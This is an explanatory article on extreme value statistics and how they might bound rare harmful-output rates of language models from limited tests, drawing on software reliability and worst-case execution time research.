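# Extreme value statistics for bounding rare AI failure rates from limited tests

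## Rare failures and the limits of counting them

Extreme value theory (EVT) is the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Statisticians use it to estimate values larger than any they have observed. They fit a curve to the largest observations and extend it to estimate how often larger ones should occur. Engineers of embedded systems, the computers inside aircraft, cars and industrial plant, apply it to the running times of programs. Since 2025 researchers have also applied it to language models, hoping to learn from a modest test how often a model will do something harmful in public use. It is an open question whether such a curve can support a safety guarantee. Researchers are trying it because the simpler method, running tests and counting the failures, breaks down when failures are rare.

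*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets for language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries will almost certainly be absent from a test of 5,000, but a service that handles a billion queries a day will produce it about a thousand times in that day. Anthropic's summary of the same work for general readers, also titled *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives the example of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals) that fails in thousands of test attempts and then works after a million attempts in real use.

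### The rule of three

A clean test record does carry some information, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose that every test fails with the same unknown probability p, and that the tests are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from one unchanging distribution. The chance that n tests all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean record very unlikely, so the analyst looks for the highest rate at which a clean record still has a 5% chance of occurring:

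(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three, and it means that after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The rule became known through medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. The paper applies the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the data were compatible with a true risk as high as 4 in 1,000 operations or 12 in 100.

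For a language model the same arithmetic gives the following.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound still allows, at a billion queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | about 1 in 174 | 5.7 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The 520 in the top row is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, computed the bound for it and also calculated how often a flawed model would pass. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would pass all 520 95% of the time, and would pass a test of 10,000 prompts 37% of the time. Counting works well enough for common failures. At a failure rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. The number of tests needed grows in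 inverse proportion to the failure rate, and no method of scoring the same passes and fails changes that.

### What the count assumes

Both the bound and the table depend on the i.i.d. assumption, which AI tests often violate. Test authors tend to write prompts in families, as paraphrases of a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 10,000 prompts provide about as much information as 2,900 independent ones. Kaur treats this correction as a first approximation, but clustering certainly makes a clean record easier to obtain, and therefore weaker evidence of a low failure rate.

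Developers also do not always make clear what they have counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports an audit of zero or near-zero results published by AI developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's denominator was the number of challenge tasks, with thirty attempts allowed at each, and the tests in Google's Gemini report allowed between five and thirty attempts depending on the challenge. None of these denominators can be used as n in the rule of three.

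Even a well-documented test record can support very different claims about an agent that works through a task in several steps, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps and an agent that failed all ten tests of each step. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if it keeps the progress it has made.

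All of these calculations also require the test to represent real use. The execution-time literature calls this representativeness, meaning that test conditions must produce the same distribution of outcomes as operation does, or a worse one. Without it, a test with no failures puts no bound on the failure rate in use, and Kaur shows why in one line of mathematics. If all the failures lie in a region of inputs that the test almost never visits and users visit almost all the time, a test of nearly any size will show no failures.

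### Ultra-reliable software

Aviation and nuclear engineers faced this problem decades before AI developers did. In the early 1990s, two papers argued that testing could not demonstrate the low failure rates required of life-critical software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, gave the example of a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no higher than one in a billion. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies side by side would reduce the expected wait for a single failure to 114 years.

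Butler and Finelli then examined two ways round the obstacle. Like EVT, both replace missing observations with a model. In reliability growth modelling, engineers record how the failure rate drops as they remove bugs, fit a trend and extend it. For one experimental program, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the failure rates implied that the target would be met once 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years of testing. The second method is redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the versions fail independently, the vote fails about three times in a trillion. But assuming independence means making a claim about rare joint failures, which are themselves hard to observe. Butler and Finelli describe a case in which single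 versions fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and two versions fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an analyst who inferred independence would estimate a system failure rate hundreds of times too low. They concluded that "extrapolation from feasible amounts of testing is dangerous", and that a model's accuracy at moderate failure rates is little reason to trust it at extremely low ones. EVT relies on the same kind of extrapolation, so the objection applies to it unless there is a separate reason to believe the curve has the assumed shape.

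Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar position by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it on the evidence. For an observer who starts out ignorant, a program that has run without failure for a time t₀ has probability t₀/(t₀ + t) of running without failure for a further time t. This probability is one half when t equals t₀, so a program needs a thousand failure-free hours to have an even chance of surviving the next thousand, and a billion to have an even chance of surviving the next billion. Strong prior beliefs would shorten the test, but the conclusion would then depend mostly on those beliefs, which would need evidence of their own.

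The two authors did not think the extreme targets absurd, since a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years. They also did not propose a fixed limit on what testing can show. They later observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that faster computers had made far longer tests feasible, and that other doubts had then become more important, such as whether the software that judges each test result is trustworthy.

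That observation also applies to language models. A query takes seconds and many copies of a model can run at once, so three billion tests is less hopeless than a million years. It is still a lot of testing for one behaviour of one model version, and Jones and colleagues describe generating even millions to billions of queries as prohibitively expensive. The answers also need grading. An automatic grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 100,000 would raise 30,000 false alarms in three billion tests, and a grader that missed certain harmful answers could report no failures for a model that produces them.

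### The need for a graded score

Counting failures discards information about how close each passing test came to failing, which EVT uses. Suppose two programs each have a time limit of 10 milliseconds, and an engineer runs each one 1,000 times. The slowest run takes 4 milliseconds for the first program and 9.9 milliseconds for the second. Both pass/fail records show no overruns in 1,000 runs, but the running times show that the second program came much closer to its limit. The spacing of the slowest few times also indicates how quickly the tail (the part of a distribution that holds its rare, most extreme values) thins out. A pass/fail record doesn't contain the values needed to fit a curve to the tail, so an analyst who has only that record must fall back on the rule of three.

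A score is useful for this purpose only if failure lies further along the same scale. This is usually true of steel beams, since a beam that bends more under a heavier load is closer to breaking. Littlewood and Strigini warned that it is often not true of software. Software failures tend to come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events, with no measurable stress rising beforehand. In that case, a long series of scores well short of failure is no evidence about a combination that nobody has tried.

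### Worst-case execution time

Running time is the graded score with the longest record in this field. A real-time program must deliver its output within a time limit, because even a correct command to an aircraft's control surfaces is useless if it arrives late. To check that all the programs sharing a processor will meet their deadlines, engineers need the worst-case execution time (WCET) of each, the longest it can ever take. Jiménez Gil, Bate and colleagues explain in *Open Challenges for Probabilistic Measurement-Based Worst-Case Execution Time* (2017) that computing the exact value is intractable, since it would require knowing every possible state of the program. Engineers have traditionally built an accurate model of the hardware and the program instead, and derived a limit from it. Such models are much harder to build for modern processors, which owe their speed to components such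 as caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. The time an instruction takes depends on what is in the cache when it runs.

Many engineers therefore measure running times instead. Very long runs are rare and hard to provoke on purpose, so the highest measured time is probably not the worst possible one, and a limit that covered every conceivable delay could waste much of the processor's capacity. As a compromise, engineers use a probabilistic worst-case execution time (pWCET), which is an upper bound on running time together with the probability that a single run exceeds it, called the exceedance probability. They choose this probability to suit the harm an overrun could do. *Modelling Probabilistic Cache Representativeness in the Presence of Arbitrary Access Patterns* (Milutinovic, Abella and Cazorla, 2016) cites a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour of operation for the most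 critical class of avionics software. A program that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 runs an hour, so if every overrun counted as a failure, the limit would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per run.

A typical measurement campaign has 1,000 runs, which on their own can support estimates of exceedance probabilities down to about one in 1,000. Engineers use EVT to extrapolate to smaller probabilities, and they call the whole procedure measurement-based probabilistic timing analysis (MBPTA).

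Milutinovic and colleagues also show how a graded score can be misleading. Some processors place data in the cache at random on each run. In a cache with 32 sets of four slots each, a program that uses five memory addresses will run much more slowly if all five land in the same set, which happens about once in a million runs. A test of 1,000 runs has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of including such a run. The other runs are fast, and their times form a smooth tail that shows no sign of the slow group. The slow group is a missed rare mode, which is a distinct group of high-risk cases too rare to appear in the test sample but common enough to appear in use.

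### Two kinds of rarity

A language model's answer either shows a harmful behaviour or does not, so researchers have to construct a graded score. Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probability of a query, which is the probability that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that draws a refusal once may still have a one in 500 chance of drawing a harmful answer the next time. For a specified answer, researchers can calculate the probability directly from the model's word probabilities. Otherwise they sample many answers and count those that show the behaviour, but counting can miss rare behaviour even among the answers to a single query. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will score zero in about 99 out of 100 batches of 100 answers.

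The score distinguishes two situations that can have the same overall failure rate. Suppose there are a million equally common queries. In one model, a single query always produces a harmful answer and the others never do. In another, every query produces a harmful answer once in a million samples. A tester who picks queries at random and samples one answer to each will find a failure rate of one in a million in both models. In the first model, an attacker who discovers the bad query can use it at will, but the developer can block it. The second model has no single query to block, and anyone who repeats an ordinary request a million times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Sampling a few queries many times can reveal the second model's failures, but it reveals the first model's only if the bad query is among those sampled.

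Jones and colleagues measure the two separately. Their behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, which detects unusual queries that fail often. Their aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful answer when n queries each receive one answer, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. In their experiments, the aggregate risk could be high even when no query had a high elicitation probability.

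Published results do not always let readers distinguish the failure rate per prompt from the rate per response. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each. These figures give the rate per prompt but are not enough to calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

### Estimates, forecasts and bounds

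Work on rare failures produces three kinds of number, which authors do not always distinguish. An estimate is a best guess at an unknown quantity. A forecast is a statement about data not yet collected, such as the highest elicitation probability among the next 90,000 queries, and has the advantage that someone can check it by collecting the data. A 95% upper bound comes from a procedure that, if its assumptions hold, produces bounds at or above the true value at least 95% of the time. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the obvious estimate of the failure rate is zero, while the 95% upper bound is 3 in 10,000.

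A method can be good at one of these tasks and unfit for another. Jones and colleagues remark that an unbiased forecasting method should underestimate half the time. That is acceptable for a forecast, but a 95% upper bound may be too low at most one time in twenty. They give no uncertainty estimates for their forecasts and list these as future work. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that a 95% upper bound adopted out of caution may backfire if it is then used as the likely rate in later predictions or decisions.

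The pWCET is defined as an upper bound, but engineers obtain it by fitting a curve to a finite set of measurements, so the number they write down is an estimate of that bound. Jiménez Gil and colleagues state that, except in the simplest cases, no measurement-based technique can guarantee that its result is on the safe side. They add that the exceedance probability read off the fitted curve usually differs from the rate at which the program exceeds the limit in practice, because the test cases are incomplete and the fit depends on the analyst's choices.

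## How extreme value theory extends a tail beyond the data

Butler and Finelli objected that a curve that fits well at moderate failure rates may be wrong at extremely low ones. EVT partly answers this objection, because two theorems restrict the shapes that the far tail of a distribution can take. An analyst therefore has a reason to choose a curve besides its fit to the data. Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, gives the example of a sea wall that must withstand every sea level of the next hundred years, when the local records cover only ten. Coles grants that critics can call extrapolating this far a leap of faith, but argues that such problems require some extrapolation and that a method with a mathematical rationale is better than one without.

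### The largest value in a block

Write X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ for n i.i.d. scores, Mₙ for the largest of them, and F(x) for the probability that a single score is at most x. The largest score is at most x only if all n scores are, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. An analyst who knew F exactly could stop there, but nobody knows F in the far tail. As n grows, F(x)ⁿ also shrinks to zero for every x below the highest possible score. Statisticians therefore rescale the maximum, subtracting a number bₙ and dividing by a positive number aₙ, and look for a fixed curve H that its distribution approaches:

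F(aₙx + bₙ)ⁿ → H(x)

Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett worked out in 1928 which curves H can be, and Boris Gnedenko gave a rigorous proof in 1943. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, as Smith and Weissman state it in *Extreme Values*, any limiting distribution of the rescaled maximum belongs to one of three families, unless it is concentrated on a single value.

We can derive an example of each family from the fact that (1 − c/n)ⁿ approaches e^(−c) as n grows. If the scores have an exponential tail, with Pr(X > x) = e^(−x), then one score exceeds x + ln n with probability e^(−x)/n. The chance that none of n scores exceeds that level therefore approaches exp(−e^(−x)), which is the Gumbel distribution. If the tail follows a power law instead, with Pr(X > x) = x^(−α), one score exceeds n^(1/α)x with probability x^(−α)/n. The maximum divided by n^(1/α) then approaches the Fréchet distribution,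 exp(−x^(−α)). Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a fixed upper limit. Their maximum lies below 1 − g/n with probability (1 − g/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−g), a member of the Weibull family.

No other families are possible because the largest value in a big block is also the largest of the maxima of the smaller blocks inside it. A limiting curve must therefore keep its form when someone takes the maximum of several draws from it, apart from a shift and a change of scale. Only these three kinds of curve do so. A single formula, the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, covers them all:

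H(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/ψ]^(−1/ξ)}

Here μ sets the position of the curve, ψ sets its spread, and ξ is the shape parameter. A positive ξ gives the Fréchet family, which has a heavy tail, and a negative ξ gives the Weibull family, which has an upper limit. As ξ approaches zero, the distribution becomes the Gumbel distribution, exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/ψ]}.

To use the theorem, an analyst divides a record into blocks, keeps the largest value in each and fits the GEV to those maxima. *Upper-bounding Program Execution Time with Extreme Value Theory* (Cazorla, Vardanega and colleagues, 2013) applies this method to running times. Coles points out that the method wastes data. For example, it discards the second-highest tide of a stormy year even if that tide exceeds the highest tide of a calm year.

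### Excesses over a threshold

The other theorem keeps every value above a high threshold u. James Pickands, and separately Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan, proved versions of it in the mid-1970s. It concerns the excess, the amount by which a score goes over u. For a wide class of distributions, and a high enough u, excesses approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution (GPD):

Pr(X > u + y, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

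Here y is the size of the excess and σ is the scale, which measures how widely the excesses spread. When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. When ξ is negative, the curve reaches zero at y = σ/|ξ|, so larger excesses have probability zero.

Smith and Weissman report that Pickands proved the two theorems equivalent: the GPD approximation holds exactly when block maxima have a limit, and the ξ is the same in both. A rough derivation shows why. Taking logarithms of F(x)ⁿ ≈ H(x) for large x gives

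n Pr(X > x) ≈ [1 + ξ(x − μ)/ψ]^(−1/ξ)

Dividing the value of this expression at u + y by its value at u gives the probability that a score above u also exceeds u + y. The n cancels, leaving the GPD with scale σ = ψ + ξ(u − μ).

### Fitting the curve

An analyst first chooses the threshold. A high threshold leaves few excesses and an uncertain fit, but a low one includes ordinary scores that can pull the fitted curve away from the true tail. In *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, Belzile and Davison (2026) review more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold and find none entirely satisfactory. They think there is no "correct threshold" because most distributions change gradually from their ordinary part to the tail. They advise keeping at least about 20 excesses, whatever the sample size.

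The next step is to estimate the scale σ and the shape ξ, usually by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed excesses most probable.

Plots help the analyst judge the fit. If the GPD holds above u, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same shape and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). From u upwards, a graph of the fitted shape against the threshold should therefore be roughly level, and a graph of the mean excess should be roughly straight. Belzile and Davison warn that these graphs are hard to read because fits at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data. A level graph also doesn't show that the curve matches the scores, so the analyst checks this with a quantile–quantile plot of each observed excess against the value that the fitted curve predicts for its rank. Coles sees little hope for a curve that describes the observed extremes badly.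 A good match is weaker evidence for the curve than a bad match is against it, because the plot has no points in the region that the analyst wants to know about.

To extrapolate, the analyst multiplies the fitted curve by the fraction of all n scores that exceeded the threshold. With N excesses, the formula is

Pr(X > u + y) ≈ (N/n) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The result should include an interval. In large samples the standard error of the fitted shape is about (1 + ξ)/√N, so 100 excesses give a standard error of about 0.1 when the shape is near zero. The uncertainty in a tail probability is lopsided, so a symmetrical margin of error describes it badly. Two common remedies are profile likelihood, which keeps all values that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, and simulation, which refits the curve to many artificial samples. Neither accounts for uncertainty from the choice of threshold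 unless the analyst builds that in, and Belzile and Davison observe that analysts often ignore this uncertainty.

Their own example shows how much the choice can matter. They applied most of the procedures to 3,311 daily summer rainfall totals from Padova, from 1878 to 2016. Among the procedures that fit a GPD by maximum likelihood, the chosen threshold ranged from 13.6 mm, with 663 excesses, to 53.1 mm, with 34. The fitted shape ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. The 100-year level, which the wettest day of a summer exceeds with probability 1 in 100, varied much less, from 108 to 125 mm, but the record is 139 years long, so estimating this level requires little extrapolation. The fits differ almost twofold when extended to the level with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is about 220 mm for a fit with shape 0.08 and about 400 mm for the fit with shape 0.24.

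### A worked failure rate

Suppose that an engineer runs 10,000 i.i.d. tests and gives each a score. A hundred scores exceed a threshold u, failure begins at u + 10, and no test has failed. If the fitted scale is 1, the estimated failure rate is

0.01 × (1 + 10ξ)^(−1/ξ)

With a shape of zero, the estimated failure rate is 0.01 × e^(−10), or about 4.5 in 10 million. With a shape of 0.2, it is 0.01 × 3^(−5), or about 4 in 100,000, which is ninety times as high. With a shape of −0.2, the curve ends at u + 5, well short of failure, so the estimated rate is zero.

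A hundred excesses are too few to tell these cases apart. If the fitted shape is zero, its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2, so the same test results are compatible with both a system that never fails and one that fails about 41,000 times a day while handling a billion queries. The table repeats the calculation for other fitted shapes.

| Fitted shape | Estimated failure rate | Rate at the upper end of the shape's 95% interval |
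|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 2 in 100 million |
| 0 | 4.5 in 10 million | 4 in 100,000 |
| 0.2 | 4 in 100,000 | 2 in 10,000 |

These figures hold the scale at 1 for simplicity. A real analysis estimates scale and shape together, and samples that give a higher shape estimate tend to give a lower scale estimate, which partly offsets the higher shape's effect on the rate. For example, with a shape of 0.2 and a scale of 0.8, the rate is about 2 in 100,000 instead of 4. The range of plausible rates is still very wide.

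For the same tests, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 in 10,000 without any assumption about the tail, whereas every figure in the table assumes that the GPD holds from u to u + 10. That assumption gains the engineer little if the tail looks heavy, because the upper figure of 2 in 10,000 is barely better than the rule of three's bound. The gain is much larger if the tail looks short, but it then depends on an upper limit to the scores that the engineer has inferred from scores below it.

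Running more tests narrows the estimate slowly. With 40,000 tests and 400 excesses, the standard error of the shape falls to 0.05, and a fitted shape of zero is compatible with failure rates from zero to about 1 in 100,000. The counting bound for 40,000 tests without a failure is 7.5 in 100,000. Lowering the threshold would also supply more excesses, but it risks fitting the curve to scores outside the tail.

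### Whether the limit exists, and how fast it is approached

Both theorems assume that a limit exists. If block maxima have one, it is a GEV, and if excesses have one, it is a GPD. Some distributions have neither. For example, when Pr(X > x) = exp(−x − sin x), the tail alternately steepens and flattens forever, so the excesses never approach a fixed curve. A finite sample cannot rule out such behaviour beyond its largest value. Cazorla and colleagues call the assumptions behind a tail model "very difficult if at all possible to verify in practice".

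Even when a limit exists, the data may be far from it. For averages, the Berry–Esséen theorem shows that, under broad conditions, the distribution of the average of n values approaches a normal distribution with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. *The PORTSEA (Portuguese School of Extremes and Applications) and a few personal scientific achievements* (2024) notes that EVT has no counterpart to this theorem. In EVT, the speed of convergence depends on the distribution of the scores, which the analyst doesn't know.

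According to *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016), the error in the extreme value approximation for the maximum of n scores shrinks roughly like 1/n if the scores are exponential, but only like 1/ln n if they are normal. Halving an error that shrinks like 1/ln n requires squaring the sample size, for example from a thousand scores to a million. Peter Hall proved in 1979 that no choice of aₙ and bₙ gives a faster rate for normal scores. *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes* (Lei, Ma and Tian, 2025) derives an exact expression for the error under the textbook choice of constants. Its leading term is (ln ln n)²/(16e ln n), which is 0.0124 for a thousand scores and 0.0115 for a million.

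A failure rate is a very small probability, so even an error of 0.01 in the distribution of a maximum can matter, and an estimate should be judged by its ratio to the true rate. *Improving extreme value statistics* (2014) uses a ratio of this kind to assess approximations, with an ideal value of 1. The ratio approaches 1 for exponential scores but falls quickly towards 0 for normal ones. According to the paper, errors are particularly severe when an analyst extends the fit beyond the data.

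An analyst who estimates the shape from data does not have to use its limiting value. For normal scores the limit is zero, but *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019) explains that a shape of about −1/(2 ln n) describes the maximum of n scores much better. This shape is −0.07 for a thousand scores and −0.04 for a million. Belzile and Davison checked the corresponding effect for excesses by fitting the GPD to ten million simulated normal scores above each of three thresholds. The fitted shapes were −0.123 for the top tenth of the distribution, −0.117 for the top twentieth and −0.088 for the top hundredth. None was close to zero, yet the fitted curves followed the true tail very closely for excess probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000.

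Further out, the match is poor. A normal score lies more than five standard deviations above the mean about 2.9 times in 10 million. If the tail is the top hundredth of the distribution and the scale is set so that the mean excess is correct, the limiting shape of zero gives a rate of 37 in 10 million, thirteen times too high. The fitted shape of −0.088 describes the data better but understates the risk, giving about 1 in 10 million, three times too low. Still further out, the fitted curve reaches its upper limit and gives a rate of zero, although a normal distribution has no upper limit.

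A shape of zero is not always the cautious choice, though engineers who fit exponential tails to running times dispute this. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the score is normal, also has a limiting shape of zero, but in Belzile and Davison's calculations the best-fitting shape for its top fifth was 0.28. Using zero instead put the level that one score in a thousand exceeds at about half its true value, while using the fitted shape gave an estimate within 3%.

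Convergence can be faster or slower, and the extrapolation better or worse, depending on which quantity the analyst fits. For disks whose radii have a tail that thins faster than exponentially, *Improving extreme value statistics* recommends fitting the curve to the disks' areas and converting the result back to radii. For instance, if the probability of a radius above r falls like e^(−r²), the probability of an area above a given size falls exponentially with that size, and convergence is quick.

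### Discrete, dependent and changing scores

Many scores take only separate values, such as whole numbers. According to *Discrete Extremes* (2017), the classical theorems can apply to such scores, when they have no upper limit, only if the ratio Pr(X > k + 1)/Pr(X > k) approaches 1 as k grows. The number of heads before the first tail in a run of coin tosses does not meet this condition, since the ratio is always one half. Poisson counts, which count independent rare events in a fixed period, do not meet it either. According to *Asymptotic tail properties of Poisson mixture distributions* (2023), the maximum of a large sample of them oscillates between two integers, so no rescaling turns its distribution into a smooth curve. *Discrete Extremes* proposes a discrete version of the GPD for such data.

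The effect of discrete scores depends on how large the steps are compared with the width of the tail. A processor counts time in whole clock cycles, but a tail thousands of cycles wide is smooth enough to fit with a continuous curve. When Belzile and Davison rounded simulated scores to steps of one hundredth of the 90th percentile, their estimates of high levels hardly changed. A count of harmful answers among ten samples is much coarser, and most of the counts may be tied at zero or one.

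Dependence causes a different problem. A slow run of a program may leave the cache in a state that slows the next run, so high scores arrive in bunches. For a stationary series, one whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, statisticians describe the bunching of extremes by the extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1. At high levels x,

Pr(Mₙ ≤ x) ≈ F(x)^(nθ)

The maximum of n dependent scores therefore behaves like the maximum of about nθ independent ones. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) credits M. R. Leadbetter with showing in 1983 that values above a high level arrive in clusters with an average size of 1/θ. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) gives an example in which these values typically arrive in threes and θ is 1/3. If a program with that pattern exceeds its time limit once in a million runs on average, the chance of at least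 one overrun in a million runs is 28%, compared with 63% if the runs were independent. But the overruns usually come in threes, which may be worse for a system that can tolerate one late result but not three.

Under broad assumptions, dependence does not change the family of the limit (*On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences*, 2010), so the GPD may still be the right curve. But dependent excesses carry less information. If the 100 excesses in the worked example came in clusters of four near-copies, they would carry only about as much information as 25 independent ones. The standard error of the shape would double to 0.2, and the upper figure for a fitted shape of zero would rise from 4 to 17 in 100,000. Families of similar prompts in an AI test have this effect even though the prompts have no order in time. Ignoring dependence can also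 distort the estimate itself. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, it made estimates of high levels much too high.

Extrapolating a tail also assumes stationarity, meaning that conditions do not change over time. Coles discusses annual maximum sea levels from 1923 to 1987 at Port Pirie in South Australia, where planners might want to know the level that the sea will exceed once in 1,000 years. That level is meaningful only if conditions stay the same, so Coles prefers to give the probability of exceeding it in a given year under current conditions. If conditions change in a known pattern, analysts can fit each season separately or vary the threshold with the conditions. They cannot do this for a change that has not happened yet, such as an update to a language model or the arrival of a new group of users.

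EVT needs representative tests as much as counting does. Cazorla and colleagues point out that an extrapolated limit on running time is valid only for the conditions the measurements cover.

A missed rare mode, like the slow cache layouts that Milutinovic and colleagues described, can make the fitted estimate too low even when the tests are independent draws from real use. Suppose that one case in 100,000 belongs to a special group, half of which fail. A sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing no member of that group. In that case, all 100 excesses come from ordinary cases, and if their fitted shape is zero, the estimated failure rate is 4.5 in 10 million. The special group alone makes the true rate at least 50 in 10 million. Both theorems still hold, but they concern the limit as the threshold rises, and a threshold high enough to reveal the special group would lie above every score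 in the sample. The counting bound of 3 in 10,000 would still be correct.

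## Execution-time experiments with an independent answer to compare

Nobody can run a program often enough to observe an overrun that happens once in 10¹³ runs. But for some simple simulated processors, researchers can calculate the distribution of running times from the processor's design alone. They can then test an extrapolation far beyond the measured range by comparing this distribution with a curve fitted to a few hundred runs.

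Burns and Edgar (2000), at the University of York, brought EVT into the field with *Predicting Computation Time for Advanced Processor Architectures*. They applied it to timing variation caused by branch prediction, in which a processor starts on the instructions likely to come next before the program reaches them. Edgar and Burns (2001), in *Statistical Analysis of WCET for Scheduling*, proposed estimating a worst-case time from test data at a chosen confidence level, and considered what that level implies about whether programs will meet their deadlines. Edgar fitted a Gumbel distribution to all the measured times. Hansen, Hissam and Moreno, in *Statistical-Based WCET Estimation and Validation*, later fitted only the tail and checked their predictions on held-out runs of industrial software.

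In 2010 David Griffin and Alan Burns criticised this early work for assuming that running times are i.i.d. and for fitting a continuous distribution to discrete times. The i.i.d. assumption is hard to defend on an ordinary processor, where the cache can carry effects from one run to the next. A program's memory addresses, which are set when it is built, also determine which of its data compete for the same cache slots, so a thousand tests of one build may all share a favourable layout that the next build lacks.

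### Changing the computer to suit the statistics

In *Measurement-Based Probabilistic Timing Analysis for Multi-path Programs* (2012), Cucu-Grosjean, Santinelli and colleagues responded by altering the processor to "bring the behaviour closer to the model", rather than modelling the complicated timing of existing hardware. They simulated a processor with random replacement, which means that a full cache discards the contents of a slot chosen at random. Finding an item in the cache (a hit) takes one cycle, and fetching it from memory (a miss) takes 100. They also reset the hardware before every run so that nothing carries over from the last one.

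Some operations, such as division, take longer for some numbers than for others. The method requires a test mode that forces these operations to take their maximum time. The measured times are then at least as long as those in normal use, and the designers rely on this to make the tests representative.

Later designs added random placement. An ordinary cache uses part of an item's memory address to decide which set of slots may hold it. With random placement, the cache assigns addresses to sets at random at the start of each run and keeps that assignment until the run ends. Engineers then don't need to reproduce the finished system's memory layout in their tests, because the assignments in test runs and real runs come from the same distribution.

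Software can achieve something similar on a conventional cache. *Probabilistic Timing Analysis on Conventional Cache Designs* (Kosmidis, Curtsinger and colleagues, 2013) used a special compiler and supporting software to move a program's functions and working memory to random addresses. The running times of three benchmark programs passed tests for i.i.d. data, and each fit needed fewer than 1,000 runs. However, the paper has no independently calculated distribution to compare the fits with. Moving code takes time, and it raised the pWCET of one artificial program almost tenfold when the main loop ran 100 times and by 66% when the loop ran 10,000 times.

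These changes make running time vary randomly with fixed probabilities. The i.i.d. assumption holds because engineers built the system to satisfy it, so success on such a system is weak evidence about systems without these changes. A language model's choice of words is random in a similar way, but the stream of user queries is not, and developers cannot redesign it.

### The 2012 procedure and its result

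Cucu-Grosjean and colleagues set out MBPTA as a repeated cycle:

1. Run the program about 100 times and record each running time.
2. Test whether the times are consistent with i.i.d. data.
3. Fit a Gumbel distribution to the block maxima.
4. Add more runs (50 at a time in the experiments), refit, and measure the difference between the new curve and the previous one. Stop when the difference has stayed below a set threshold for five rounds in a row.
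5. Extend the final curve to the required exceedance probability and read off the running time. This is the pWCET.

The second step used two standard tests on 10,000 runs of each program. One checked whether times above and below the average followed each other in random order, and the other checked whether two smaller samples could have come from the same distribution. All the programs passed. The second test was weak because the team drew both samples at random from the same 10,000 runs. The samples would probably have matched even if the running times had drifted during the measurements. The reset before each run and the random cache are better reasons to believe the data were i.i.d.

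Fitting a Gumbel distribution fixes the shape parameter at zero. This removes the largest source of uncertainty in the failure rate calculated above, but the result then depends on the tail being exponential or shorter.

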